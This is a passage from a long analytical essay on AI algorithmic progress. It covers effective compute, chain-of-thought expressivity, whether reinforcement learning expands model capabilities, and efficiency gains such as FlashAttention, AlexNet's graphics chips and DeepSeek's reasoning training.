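A gain of 3,900 on one measure and none on another is hard to interpret as an amount of computation. More pretraining improves a model at most things, whereas many of these techniques help with only one. Some figures are also inflated. The largest PaLM model had trained on too little text for its size, which made the gain from step-by-step reasoning look bigger, and newer models gave smaller gains. The team's fitted line for cleaned text combined with a vote among many answers implied a gain of 1.2 million on a mathematics benchmark, which they thought implausible. A number that large can just mean that extra pretraining barely helps on that test.

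A language model by itself cannot browse the web or run code, however much computation goes into its training. Davidson and colleagues therefore gave no figure for the gain in effective compute from many of the programs that let models do so.

Techniques have changed faster than researchers have measured their effects. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by Anson Ho and Arden Berg that the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was worth about as much as using 10 times the pretraining computation, but at a much higher cost per answer. Epoch AI's best guess in February 2026 was that all software progress in training, including post-training, cuts the computation needed by a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 50. It described the evidence as shoddy and said that developers had published too little about their post-training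 computation to establish a trend.

Reinforcement learning is one of the main sources of recent progress, but Forethought found no work that measures how the gain from it varies with training computation. Forethought suspects that it varies a lot. Reinforcement learning works by strengthening successes, so a model too weak to succeed even occasionally learns little from it, and small models level off far below larger ones. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, so nobody yet knows whether the gain stays the same as training computation grows.

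### The gains that remain

Even a perfect measurement of effective compute would show only how large past gains were. Suppose two developers both report that software has doubled their effective compute three times. One raised utilisation from 10 to 80 percent of its chips' peak rate, so it can gain at most another factor of 1.25 this way. The other found three better learning methods. Nobody knows how many more there are, if any, and we can't calculate that from the chips' peak rate.

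A forecaster also cannot find the combined gain from known improvements by multiplying their separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues separately measured the gain from each of four changes made to the Transformer since 2017. Multiplying these gains predicted a combined factor of 3.55, but a model with all four changes improved on a model with none by a factor of only 1.33.

This matters for whether AI progress can sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research by dividing the past growth of algorithmic efficiency by the past growth of research effort, and get a value of about 1. To apply it to AI researchers, they assume that human and AI effort add to the existing stock of algorithms in the same way. But the past ratio depends on the mix of improvements people happened to find. If AI systems find mostly faster kernels, their return could start above 1 and then fall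 sharply, and we could not predict the fall from the earlier record of A × T.

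## Are there improvements that extra computation cannot replace?

A capability-ceiling gain makes possible something that the old method could not achieve with any amount of compute, so it cannot be expressed as an equivalent increase in compute. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes lists reinforcement learning, tools and the ability to handle images among changes that are "not really quantifiable" as efficiency. But a change that is hard to quantify may still be a very large efficiency gain. To distinguish a ceiling gain from a large efficiency gain, researchers need either a proof that the old method must fail or an experiment in which it keeps failing as it is given more compute.

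### What a Transformer can compute in one pass

Mathematicians have proofs about one such limit, which comes from a Transformer's fixed number of layers. A Transformer that has to answer as soon as it has read a question performs the same number of sequential steps whether the question has ten words or ten thousand. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and the question lists a series of swaps and asks where the ball ends up. Following the ball in order takes one step per swap, so a long enough list requires more steps than the model has layers.

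*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) builds on earlier proofs that a Transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits can solve these problems with a fixed number of layers of simple gates, however long the input is. Most computer scientists believe the cup problem is outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it.

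The limit moves if the model may write notes before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought. The model reads its own notes, so they carry results from one pass to the next. Let n be the length of the input and t(n) the number of tokens the model may write. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n) + \log n)$$

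The middle term is the set of problems that some Transformer can solve by writing that many tokens. The left side is the set that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t(n) steps. The right side is the set it can solve with about t(n) + log n cells of memory. The proof of the left half uses a Transformer that writes one token for each step of the machine and uses attention to look up what the machine stored earlier.

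| Written tokens | For n = 1,000 | What the model can compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | About 10 | Slightly more at most, with no known problem where it helps |
| About n | 1,000 | Can follow the cups, or simulate any machine with a fixed number of states |
| About n² | 1 million | Can also tell whether a route exists through a network of one-way links |
| Any fixed power of n | Varies | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

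These results describe an idealised Transformer whose numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the text's length. The proof that written steps help also assumes that each attention head attends equally to some tokens and ignores the rest, and that the layers normalise their inputs in a slightly more general way than usual.

The proofs also concern the best possible parameters, which training may not find. A trained model might write thousands of tokens and still lose track of the ball. The proofs do not rule out tracking any particular list of swaps without written steps, either. A model could combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which takes about 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million, so a model with more layers can handle longer lists. On long enough inputs, longer training cannot replace written steps if the number of layers is fixed. The developer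 can instead add layers or let the model write more tokens per answer, and both are also forms of extra computation.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Reinforcement learning trains models to make good use of written steps. In 2025 researchers began to disagree about whether it gives a model new abilities or only makes the old ones more reliable. They mostly measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

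$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is called pass@k. Because each attempt uses computation, pass@k shows how much extra computation can improve an old model's results, provided that something, such as a set of tests, can pick out the right answer. If the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) matches the trained model's pass@k at large k, the training was an efficiency gain that reduced the number of attempts needed.

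Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that it does catch up, and usually pulls ahead. They compared Qwen and Llama models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. Their results for a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics show the pattern:

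| Reinforcement learning steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

With enough attempts, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. Its trained counterpart of the same size solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. Lucky guesses could inflate such counts, so the team read the base model's reasoning on 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one valid solution for 24. The programming results followed the same pattern, and guesses almost never pass a full set of tests. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports this on a small scale. On 29 problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's usual answer was wrong before reinforcement learning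 and right after it, but the base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA disagreed in 2025 with their ProRL project. They argued that base models catch up only in subjects that pretraining already covered well. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for an unusually long time, took steps to keep its answers varied, and pointed to logic puzzles that the base model did poorly on.

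Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, then compared ProRL's models with their base model question by question, allowing at least 1,024 attempts. Of 3,404 questions, the newer ProRL model and the base model both solved 2,388, ProRL alone solved another 48, and the base model alone solved another 175. ProRL was much more efficient on a hard graph-colouring puzzle, where it was right 96 percent of the time on the first attempt, against 12 percent for the base model, but both reached 100 percent within 2,048 attempts. Still, 39 of the 48 questions that only ProRL solved were outside mathematics, as Liu and colleagues would expect, and on three puzzles an earlier ProRL model kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts tested.

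The way reinforcement learning works helps to explain why new successes are rare. GRPO, a widely used method, makes a group of attempts at each problem and scores each one against the group's average:

$$\text{advantage}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

Here r is the reward for an attempt, r̄ the group's average reward, σ the spread of the rewards and ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If every attempt fails, every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model then learns nothing from the problems it cannot yet solve. They gave models a stronger teacher's worked solutions for about 20 such problems and near misses in each of three rounds, followed by ordinary reinforcement learning. Across five models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points on average, while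 reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5. The teacher provided outside information, so the result does not show that a model could have found these solutions by itself.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) that a falling pass@256 can hide new abilities. If a model solves a problem once in eight training attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is already close to 1. More training on that problem cannot help by this measure, but it makes the model's answers less varied, so the model loses rare successes on other problems. Some problems that a seven-billion-parameter model had never solved in 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but the model stopped solving a larger number of others.

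Their remedy penalises failed attempts and trains almost entirely on problems with no successes yet. It raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53 to 63 percent, which is only three more problems on a 30-problem exam. On three other tests, the gain was at most 0.4 points.

All of these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the largest models, which companies train with far more reinforcement learning.

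### New combinations of old skills

A model may know how to carry out every step of a solution and still fail to put the steps together. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) started with a model that had already learned separate ways of transforming a string of characters. Reinforcement learning taught it to combine them in ways it had not seen, including longer chains than any in its training, but next-token training on the same data did not.

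*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a conflicting result. Reinforcement learning extended the calculations a model could chain together from two parts to as many as five, but only if the model had already seen worked examples of two-part chains. Without those examples, the model did not improve, even though it had the separate skills. *OMEGA* (2025) likewise found that models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately mostly failed when a problem needed both, and that accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new kind of strategy.

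The base model's rare successes may explain the conflict. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) trained small models to do two operations on five-digit strings, moving the first digit to the end and adding three to the first digit. Qwen3-1.7B could do each operation perfectly but solved none of 150 problems that mixed the two, in 64 attempts each, and reinforcement learning left it at zero. After 100 worked examples of mixed problems, it solved 6 percent at the first attempt, and reinforcement learning then raised this to 45 percent.

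Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, found something similar in models small enough that they could control all the training data. They pretrained the models on problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. Reinforcement learning never raised pass@128 on problems of that length. But reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models already solved occasionally, raised pass@128 even on problems with 15 to 20, which they had almost always failed. Reinforcement learning can apparently build new abilities out of old ones, provided the model already solves some of the problems it is trained on.

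### Learning from experience

People wrote most of the text that language models learn from, and next-token prediction trains a model to predict that text, mistakes included. More computation brings the model closer to what people would write, which may not be the best answer. By contrast, a system that learns from experience acts, observes the result and becomes more likely to repeat what worked.

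The best-known example is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2017. It started with random moves and learned only from games against itself. A search through possible continuations found better moves than the program's neural network proposed alone. Training then adjusted the network to propose those moves and to predict the winner, which made the next search better. After three days the program won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. The team also trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts, and it predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did but played worse.

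In Go, learning by self-play looks like a capability-ceiling gain, because more imitation would only have produced a better imitator. In principle, enough computation could still replace all of the learning, since Go is a finite game and an exhaustive search would play it perfectly. Such a search will never be feasible, because Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions.

Language models may not be able to improve in the same way as Go programs. Yue and colleagues point out that a language model has vastly more possible answers than a Go player has moves, so a model that started from scratch would almost never produce anything worth rewarding. Pretraining solves this by making sensible answers likely, but it also keeps the model close to ideas in its training data. Yue and colleagues suggest letting models act in an environment over many turns to gain new experience.

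Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested a simple version of this with a model that could use a search tool. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding out who directed a film and then the director's nationality. If a model is allowed only one search per attempt, retrying does not help unless it already knows the director. With up to five searches per attempt and 64 attempts, the base model solved 77 of 100 such questions and the version trained by reinforcement learning solved 81. The trained version solved five questions that the base model missed and missed one that the base model solved, a difference that could easily be chance. On mathematics without a search tool, both solved 84.

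### Learning from less data

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days of training, more than a person could play in a lifetime, because a computer can simulate the whole game. Nobody can speed up a drug trial or a growing season like that, so a model learning from them has to learn more from each result.

People seem to need far fewer words to learn than language models do. A child encounters perhaps 100 million words by the early teens, while Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. The comparison is not quite fair, because children also see, touch and try things, and evolution has shaped their brains.

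The loss curve gives a sense of what matching a person would take. It predicts that the lowest loss a model of any size could reach is about 4.3 with only 100 million tokens of fresh text, and 1.85 with 15 trillion. To reach 1.85 with 100 million tokens, a new learning method would have to make B about 78 times smaller or raise the exponent b from 0.37 to 0.60. These numbers are only a rough guide because they extend the curve far below the amounts of text that it describes well.

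Extra computation can compensate slightly for a shortage of data, as it did when Kim and colleagues averaged several models. It can also generate practice problems in subjects where a program can check the answers, but it cannot supply the results of experiments that nobody has run. A model that learned from as little data as a person does could become useful in a research field with only a few hundred relevant results, where a less efficient learner would fail however many chips it had. Byrnes predicts a future kind of AI whose abilities do not rely on training data at all, but no such system exists yet.

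### What an experiment can establish

An experiment can show that an old method failed within a given budget, but not that it would fail with every budget. Wu and colleagues explain that a language model normally gives every possible next token a probability above zero, so every finite answer also has a probability above zero. Yue and colleagues concede that even tokens picked at random would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts. With unlimited attempts, pass@k would be 100 percent before any reinforcement learning, so no method could raise it.

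A run of failures also does not show that success is impossible. After n failures in a row, we can be 95 percent confident only that the chance of success is below about 3/n, which is 1.2 percent for 256 failures. One of Qu's models, Gemma-3-1B, solved none of the 150 mixed problems in 64 attempts each, just like Qwen3-1.7B, yet reinforcement learning raised its first-attempt success rate from zero to 48 percent. This was possible because, according to the training logs, Gemma could already solve 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning.

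A workable reading of "cannot replace" is therefore "cannot replace with any feasible amount of computation". A seven-billion-parameter model uses about 1.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to write a 1,000-token answer, so the computation that trained Llama 3 70B would be enough for about 450 billion attempts at one problem. Suppose the solution takes 12 decisions in a row, and the model has a 10 percent chance of getting each one right. Only one attempt in a trillion would then succeed on average, so all 450 billion would probably fail. If reinforcement learning raised the chance for each decision to 90 percent, 28 percent of attempts would succeed.

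On long tasks, making existing abilities more reliable can raise the capability ceiling in practice, even if the base model could already take every step. Whether this counts as a ceiling gain depends on the computation budget, so anyone who claims one should state how much computation the old method was allowed. As chips get cheaper, some ceiling gains will become efficiency gains.

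## When have efficiency gains made new abilities possible?

A gain that only makes computation cheaper usually doesn't lead to a new ability, but it can, because price limits how much computation is feasible. Suppose a lab can spend $1 million on an experiment, and a better kernel makes training three times as fast. An experiment that used to cost $300,000 now costs $100,000, which saves money but doesn't let the lab learn anything it couldn't have learned before. One that used to cost $2 million now costs about $670,000, so the lab can run it for the first time. One that used to cost $30 million now costs $10 million, which is still more than the lab can spend.

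The lab could also have waited. If the computation it can afford grows by a factor r each year, a saving by a factor s brings an experiment forward by at most

$$t = \frac{\log s}{\log r} \text{ years}$$

A threefold saving in computation lets a lab reach an ability up to 1.6 years sooner if the computation it can afford doubles every year, and up to 4.2 years sooner if it grows by 30 percent a year. A lab with three times as much money could reach the same ability without the saving and without waiting. So whether a saving made an ability possible depends on who else could have paid the original cost, and when.

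### Graphics chips and AlexNet

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest with a neural network now known as AlexNet. Programs in the contest learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, then made five guesses at the category of each new photograph. The winning entry, which averaged several networks, missed the right category 15.3 percent of the time, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up.

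AlexNet is a convolutional network, which slides small pattern detectors across an image. Yann LeCun and colleagues had used such networks to read handwritten digits since 1989, but running a large one had since become much cheaper. A convolution repeats the same few multiplications at every position in the image, so it suits graphics chips, which perform many operations at once. Krizhevsky wrote code to run the network on two GTX 580 cards, which were made for video games and had 3 gigabytes of memory each. Training took five to six days.

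On hardware ten times slower, the run would have taken about two months, and the team could have tried six or seven versions in a year instead of more than sixty. A smaller network would have done worse, since removing any of the five convolutional layers hurt the results. The team also used part of the extra speed to improve learning with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that the network can't simply memorise its examples. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps, but without it the network overfitted badly.

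A richer lab could have paid to train AlexNet without graphics chips. In 2012, Google trained a different image network for three days on 16,000 ordinary processor cores. Training AlexNet took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. If each core performed five billion operations a second, AlexNet would have needed only 2 or 3 percent of the core time Google used, plus any time lost coordinating the machines. Google had enough computation but was testing another method, which learned from unlabelled images.

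Other researchers were close behind Krizhevsky, or even ahead of him. Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Switzerland had won a traffic-sign contest in 2011 with convolutional networks on graphics chips. A similar result would probably have come within a year or two without Krizhevsky's kernels, but a university group might have waited much longer without graphics chips. If ordinary processors double in speed every two years, a tenfold speedup is equivalent to more than six years of processor improvement. The result also required a large set of labelled photographs, which was only a few years old.

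### How FlashAttention avoids slow memory

FlashAttention is a clearer example because it leaves the model unchanged. In attention, each token has a query, a key and a value, which are short lists of numbers. The model compares a token's query with the keys of other tokens to get scores, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average the values. A text of N tokens has N² scores, so 1,024 tokens give about a million and 16,384 tokens give 268 million. Each layer does this calculation several times in parallel.

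A standard program writes all the scores to the chip's main memory, reads them back to calculate the weights, writes the weights, and reads those back to average the values. On NVIDIA's A100 chip, main memory moves at most 2 terabytes a second. Small memories next to the arithmetic units move about 19 terabytes a second, but each holds only 192 kilobytes, far too little for all the scores. The arithmetic units therefore spend much of their time waiting for data.

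Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, load the queries, keys and values into the small memories one block at a time and never write the full table of scores to main memory. The difficulty is that each weight depends on every score in its row. A score s gets a weight proportional to eˢ, and the program has to divide by the sum of these exponentials over all tokens. It solves this by keeping three running results for each query: the largest score so far (m), the sum of exponentials relative to that largest score (ℓ), and the matching weighted sum of values (o). To combine two blocks, it rescales both to the larger maximum:

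$$m = \max(m_1, m_2), \quad \ell = e^{m_1-m}\ell_1 + e^{m_2-m}\ell_2, \quad o = e^{m_1-m}o_1 + e^{m_2-m}o_2$$

After the last block, the output is o/ℓ. Here is an example with four tokens and single numbers as values:

| | Scores | Values | m | ℓ | o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 1, 3 | 10, 20 | 3 | 1.135 | 21.35 |
| Block 2 | 2, 5 | 30, 40 | 5 | 1.050 | 41.49 |
| Combined | | | 5 | 1.203 | 44.38 |

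The output is 44.38/1.203, or 36.9. Calculating all four weights at once also gives 36.9. The two procedures are algebraically identical, so their results can differ only by rounding.

FlashAttention keeps m and ℓ and recalculates the scores block by block for the backward pass instead of storing them. In a test on a medium-sized GPT-2 model, this raised the arithmetic from 66.6 to 75.2 billion operations but cut memory traffic from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes. The time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds.

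The gain for a whole training run is smaller and depends on the length of the text. Training BERT on passages of 512 tokens took 17.4 minutes instead of the record 20.0. For a small GPT-2 model, Dao and colleagues compared FlashAttention with Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's optimised training program, using perplexity, a measure of prediction error in which lower is better:

| Program | Tokens read at once | Training time | Perplexity |
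|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 1,024 | 4.7 days | 18.2 |
| FlashAttention | 1,024 | 2.7 days | 18.2 |
| FlashAttention | 4,096 | 3.6 days | 17.5 |

The model was equally good and finished sooner with the same context length. Quadrupling the context length made it better, and it still finished sooner than the Megatron-LM version.

The clearest example is Path-X, a test in which a model receives a 128 × 128 image one pixel at a time, as 16,384 tokens, and must determine whether a path joins two points. Earlier Transformers either ran out of memory or did no better than guessing, which gives 50 percent. With FlashAttention, a Transformer scored 61.4 percent. An approximate variant, which skips parts of the score table, scored 63.1 percent on a version of the test with 65,536 tokens.

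This was new only for Transformers. S4, a different kind of network described by Albert Gu and colleagues in 2021, already scored above 80 percent on Path-X. In December 2021, six months before FlashAttention, Markus Rabe and Charles Staats at Google had also published a way to calculate attention in pieces, which saved memory but little or no time. A lab with enough chips could have used that method, or divided the attention scores among many chips, to reach 16,384 tokens without FlashAttention. The 1.7-fold speedup over Megatron-LM equals about nine months of growth for a lab that can afford twice as much computation each year.

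### Attention in 2026

Exact attention kernels now have little room left to improve on a given chip. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) reached 71 percent of the 16-bit peak rate of NVIDIA's B200, so even a perfect kernel could be only 1.4 times as fast. The B200 multiplies matrices about twice as fast as the chip before it but calculates exponentials no faster, so the exponentials now limit the kernel's speed. FlashAttention-4 therefore calculates some of them with polynomials on other parts of the chip. Later that year, *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) gained another 7.3 percent on average over 24 test cases. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that improves programs, has also sped up a FlashAttention kernel.

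Context lengths have grown much more than kernel speeds. GPT-2 could process 1,024 tokens at a time, and the models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) can process a million. FlashAttention's memory use grows in proportion to the length of the text, but *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) points out that the amount of arithmetic still grows with the square of the length. Processing a thousand times as many tokens therefore requires computing a million times as many attention scores, an increase that no kernel can offset.

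DeepSeek instead changed what the model calculates. DeepSeek-V4 compresses the keys and values of earlier tokens into fewer entries, and some of its layers use only some of those entries. With a million tokens of context, the larger V4 model needs 27 percent as much computation per generated token as DeepSeek-V3.2, in a count that gives low-precision operations less weight. This is a compute-efficiency gain because the outputs differ from those of full attention. Google had already offered million-token contexts with Gemini 1.5 in 2024, so V4 did not make them possible, but it reduced the computation they require enough for routine use.

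### Cheaper attempts and reasoning models

Reasoning models learn by writing long attempts at problems, so the computation needed to generate text limits how much training they can do. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the training of R1-Zero from the base version of DeepSeek-V3. At each of 10,400 steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, for a total of 5.3 million attempts. Each attempt could be up to 32,768 tokens long until step 8,200, and up to 65,536 after that. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent over the run, with a jump when DeepSeek raised the length limit but kept the same learning algorithm.

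Two features of DeepSeek-V3 reduced the computation and memory that these attempts needed. Because it is a mixture-of-experts model, it needs about an eleventh as much arithmetic per token as the dense Llama 3.1 405B. It also needs less memory for its cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recalculate them for every new one. During training, the model learns to compress the keys and values of all its attention heads into one shorter list of numbers.

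A smaller cache lets a chip work on more attempts at once. The chip has to load the model's parameters for each round of new tokens, and one load can serve every attempt in progress. Suppose 40 gigabytes are free for the cache, and each attempt has reached 32,768 tokens. Using the cache sizes in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) and, for the newest model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026):

| Model | Cache per token | Cache per attempt | Attempts that fit |
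|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 516 KB | 16.9 GB | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 327 KB | 10.7 GB | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 KB | 2.3 GB | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.89 KB | 0.03 GB | Over 1,000 |

The last row leaves out a small, fixed-size cache for the most recent tokens. In practice, the amount of arithmetic would become the limit long before a thousand attempts.

DeepSeek also used speculative decoding to finish the longest attempts sooner. Because it used GRPO, it did not need the second large network that an older method, PPO, trains to predict rewards.

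The R1-Zero run took 512 chips about 198 hours, or roughly 101,000 chip-hours, compared with 2.8 million for training DeepSeek-V3. At $2 per chip-hour, that is about $200,000. If the cost had risen in proportion to the arithmetic, the same run on a dense model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would have cost about $2.2 million, which a large company could easily have paid. DeepSeek's particular savings were not necessary to build a reasoning model, since OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, four months before DeepSeek released R1. But OpenAI has not published how much o1 cost to train or how cheaply it generated text, so o1 is not evidence that expensive attempts would have been enough.

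Making text generation free in 2019 would not have produced a reasoning model either. Epoch AI suggests that reasoning training would probably have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2, even if someone had thought of it. DeepSeek's base model solved 15.6 percent of the AIME math problems before reinforcement learning, so the training had some successes to strengthen.

Using less computation per attempt matters more for how far developers can take the method. When a model compares each new token with all the earlier ones, doubling the length of an answer requires about four times as much attention computation. DeepSeek-V4's developers identify this as a limit on further gains from longer reasoning. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the computation per generated token rises by only a quarter as the context grows from 4,000 to a million tokens. Its developers report no new algorithm in post-training.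 They created more tasks and had the model make more attempts, and they say it now matches leading closed models on several tests of agents, though it still trails on scientific work that needs expert knowledge. Because the tasks and base model also changed, these results do not show how much more efficient generation contributed.

### When a speedup deserves the credit

A throughput gain made an ability possible if cost was the only obstacle and nobody was about to pay the old price. The learning method, the data and a good enough starting model must already have existed.

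By this standard, FlashAttention was the main reason for the Transformer's Path-X result, but it probably brought that result forward by months rather than years. AlexNet's success depended on dropout and the labelled photographs as well as on graphics chips, which mattered most to researchers who could not afford thousands of processors. For reasoning models, more efficient generation made extra attempts practical, and reinforcement learning turned those attempts into better answers.

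To make new abilities possible, a speedup also requires an existing idea that can use it. Making attention ten times faster in 2010 would have achieved very little, because nobody invented the Transformer until 2017. Once a lab has run the experiments that a speedup makes feasible, it needs another speedup or a new idea to make further progress.

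## How much of past progress came from chips, efficiency and better learning?

Between 2012 and 2025, developers usually combined several changes at once, such as buying better chips, writing faster kernels, collecting better text and changing how their models learn, and they published few of the details. Outsiders can often estimate how much computation a model used and how well it performs. Researchers use this to estimate how much improvement the extra computation should have produced, and call the rest of the improvement algorithmic progress.

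Suppose a model in 2020 needed 8 × 10²¹ FLOP to reach a certain loss, and another in 2022 reached the same loss with 10²¹. The requirement fell eightfold in 24 months, which is three halvings, or one every eight months. This calculation doesn't require knowing what the second developer did differently.

### Progress as a leftover

Few pairs of models match so neatly. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, instead fitted a single curve to about 231 models from 2012 to 2023, using their prediction errors on Wikipedia articles and an older collection of text called the Penn Treebank. They took the loss curve of Hoffmann and colleagues and let every parameter and every token count for more as the years passed:

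$$L = \frac{A}{(N e^{nt})^{a}} + \frac{B}{(D e^{dt})^{b}}$$

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and n and d are fitted growth rates. The formula omits the irreducible loss E because the data did not determine it precisely, and adding it back barely changed the results. Training computation is proportional to N × D, so efficiency grows at the rate n + d, and the computation needed for a given loss halves every (ln 2)/(n + d) years.

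The main estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given performance halves about every eight months, which makes methods about 2.8 times as efficient each year. Most people round this to three, but the uncertainty is large. The preprint's preferred fit gave 8.4 months, while the version Ho and colleagues published at NeurIPS gave 6.1. Across all the fits in the published version, the median was 7.5 months, with a 95 percent interval from 1.7 to 22.5 months, equivalent to a yearly gain of anywhere from 1.4-fold to 130-fold.

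The trend gives a total gain of about 22,000-fold when extended over 2014 to 2023. Training computation grew roughly a million-fold over the same years, which accounts for 58 percent of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. Nobody observed the 22,000-fold gain directly, and no comparison in the dataset shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. Later writers often cite the figure for 2012 to 2023, but a halving every eight months over those eleven years would give about 93,000-fold.

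The time term includes the effects of everything that changed over the years except model size (N) and the amount of training text (D). Better text therefore counts as a better algorithm, but faster kernels do not, because they change neither N nor D. A lab that doubled its utilisation and trained for the same number of days appears to have used twice the computation.

The curve also treats all labs in a given year as having equally good methods. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this could badly bias the result if the labs with the best methods also tend to use the most computation. Anson Ho, the study's first author, wrote for Epoch AI in 2026 that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than his team's estimate.

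Finally, the preferred fit assumes that an improvement gives the same proportional gain at every scale. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which the exponents a and b changed over time, and these predicted the data almost as well. The dataset was not enough to show which assumption is right, so progress on the question came from experiments.

### Testing the inventions one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the factor of 22,000 with known inventions. They trained a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component with an older one, and measured how much more computation the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

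| Change to a small Transformer | Gain measured on its own |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| A newer way to encode the position of each token (rotary instead of sinusoidal) | 1.44 |
| A newer function inside each layer (SwiGLU instead of GeLU) | 1.17 |
| A simpler rescaling formula (RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm) | 1.09 |
| A newer learning-rate schedule | Under 1.05 |

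All the inventions they tested, including the AdamW optimizer and the Transformer, together gave a gain of less than a factor of 10 at this scale. For methods they could not easily test on such a small model, such as mixtures of experts, they used other people's results. Those methods added less than another factor of 10, for a total under 100. They also noticed that the papers introducing an improvement usually reported larger gains than later comparisons did.

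Even a total of this kind is too high if it comes from multiplying separate gains. Four changes that should have given a combined gain of 3.55x gave only 1.33x. Adding the step from LSTM to Transformer raised the product to 21.7x and the measured gain to 7.9x.

They explain this with an analogy to cars. A modern car with a Model T engine runs worse than a Model T did, because the engine doesn't suit the other parts. Similarly, an old component may do more damage in a modern Transformer than it did in the old design. If so, each separate test measures both the loss of the new component and the poor fit of the old one, and multiplying the results counts the poor fit several times.

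The size of this effect is less certain than its direction. The 1.33 figure comes from comparing curves fitted to many runs, while comparing individual training runs gives 2.7, which isn't far below 3.55.

### The Transformer's growing lead

Since small models could not account for the missing gains, Gundlach and colleagues tested whether the gains grow with scale. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of up to about 29 million parameters and fitted a curve to the best loss at each budget C. The latest version of their study gives:

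$$L_{\text{Transformer}} = 1.9 + 86.2\,C^{-0.093} \qquad L_{\text{LSTM}} = 1.9 + 39.7\,C^{-0.067}$$

Setting the two losses equal shows how many times more computation the LSTM needs to match a Transformer trained with C:

$$g(C) \approx 9.4 \times 10^{-6} \times C^{0.388}$$

Each tenfold increase in computation multiplies the Transformer's lead by about 2.4.

| Computation used by the Transformer (FLOP) | Multiple an LSTM needs | Basis |
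|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 6 | Experiments |
| 10¹⁷ | 37 | Edge of the experiments |
| 10²⁰ | 540 | Extrapolation |
| 10²³ | 7,900 | Extrapolation |

The last row lies about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiments, so small errors in the exponents would produce large errors in the estimate. The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and almost nobody did the same for LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap. Still, the Transformer's lead clearly grew within the range the team tested, which contradicts the assumption of a constant gain.

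### Correcting the balance of size and data

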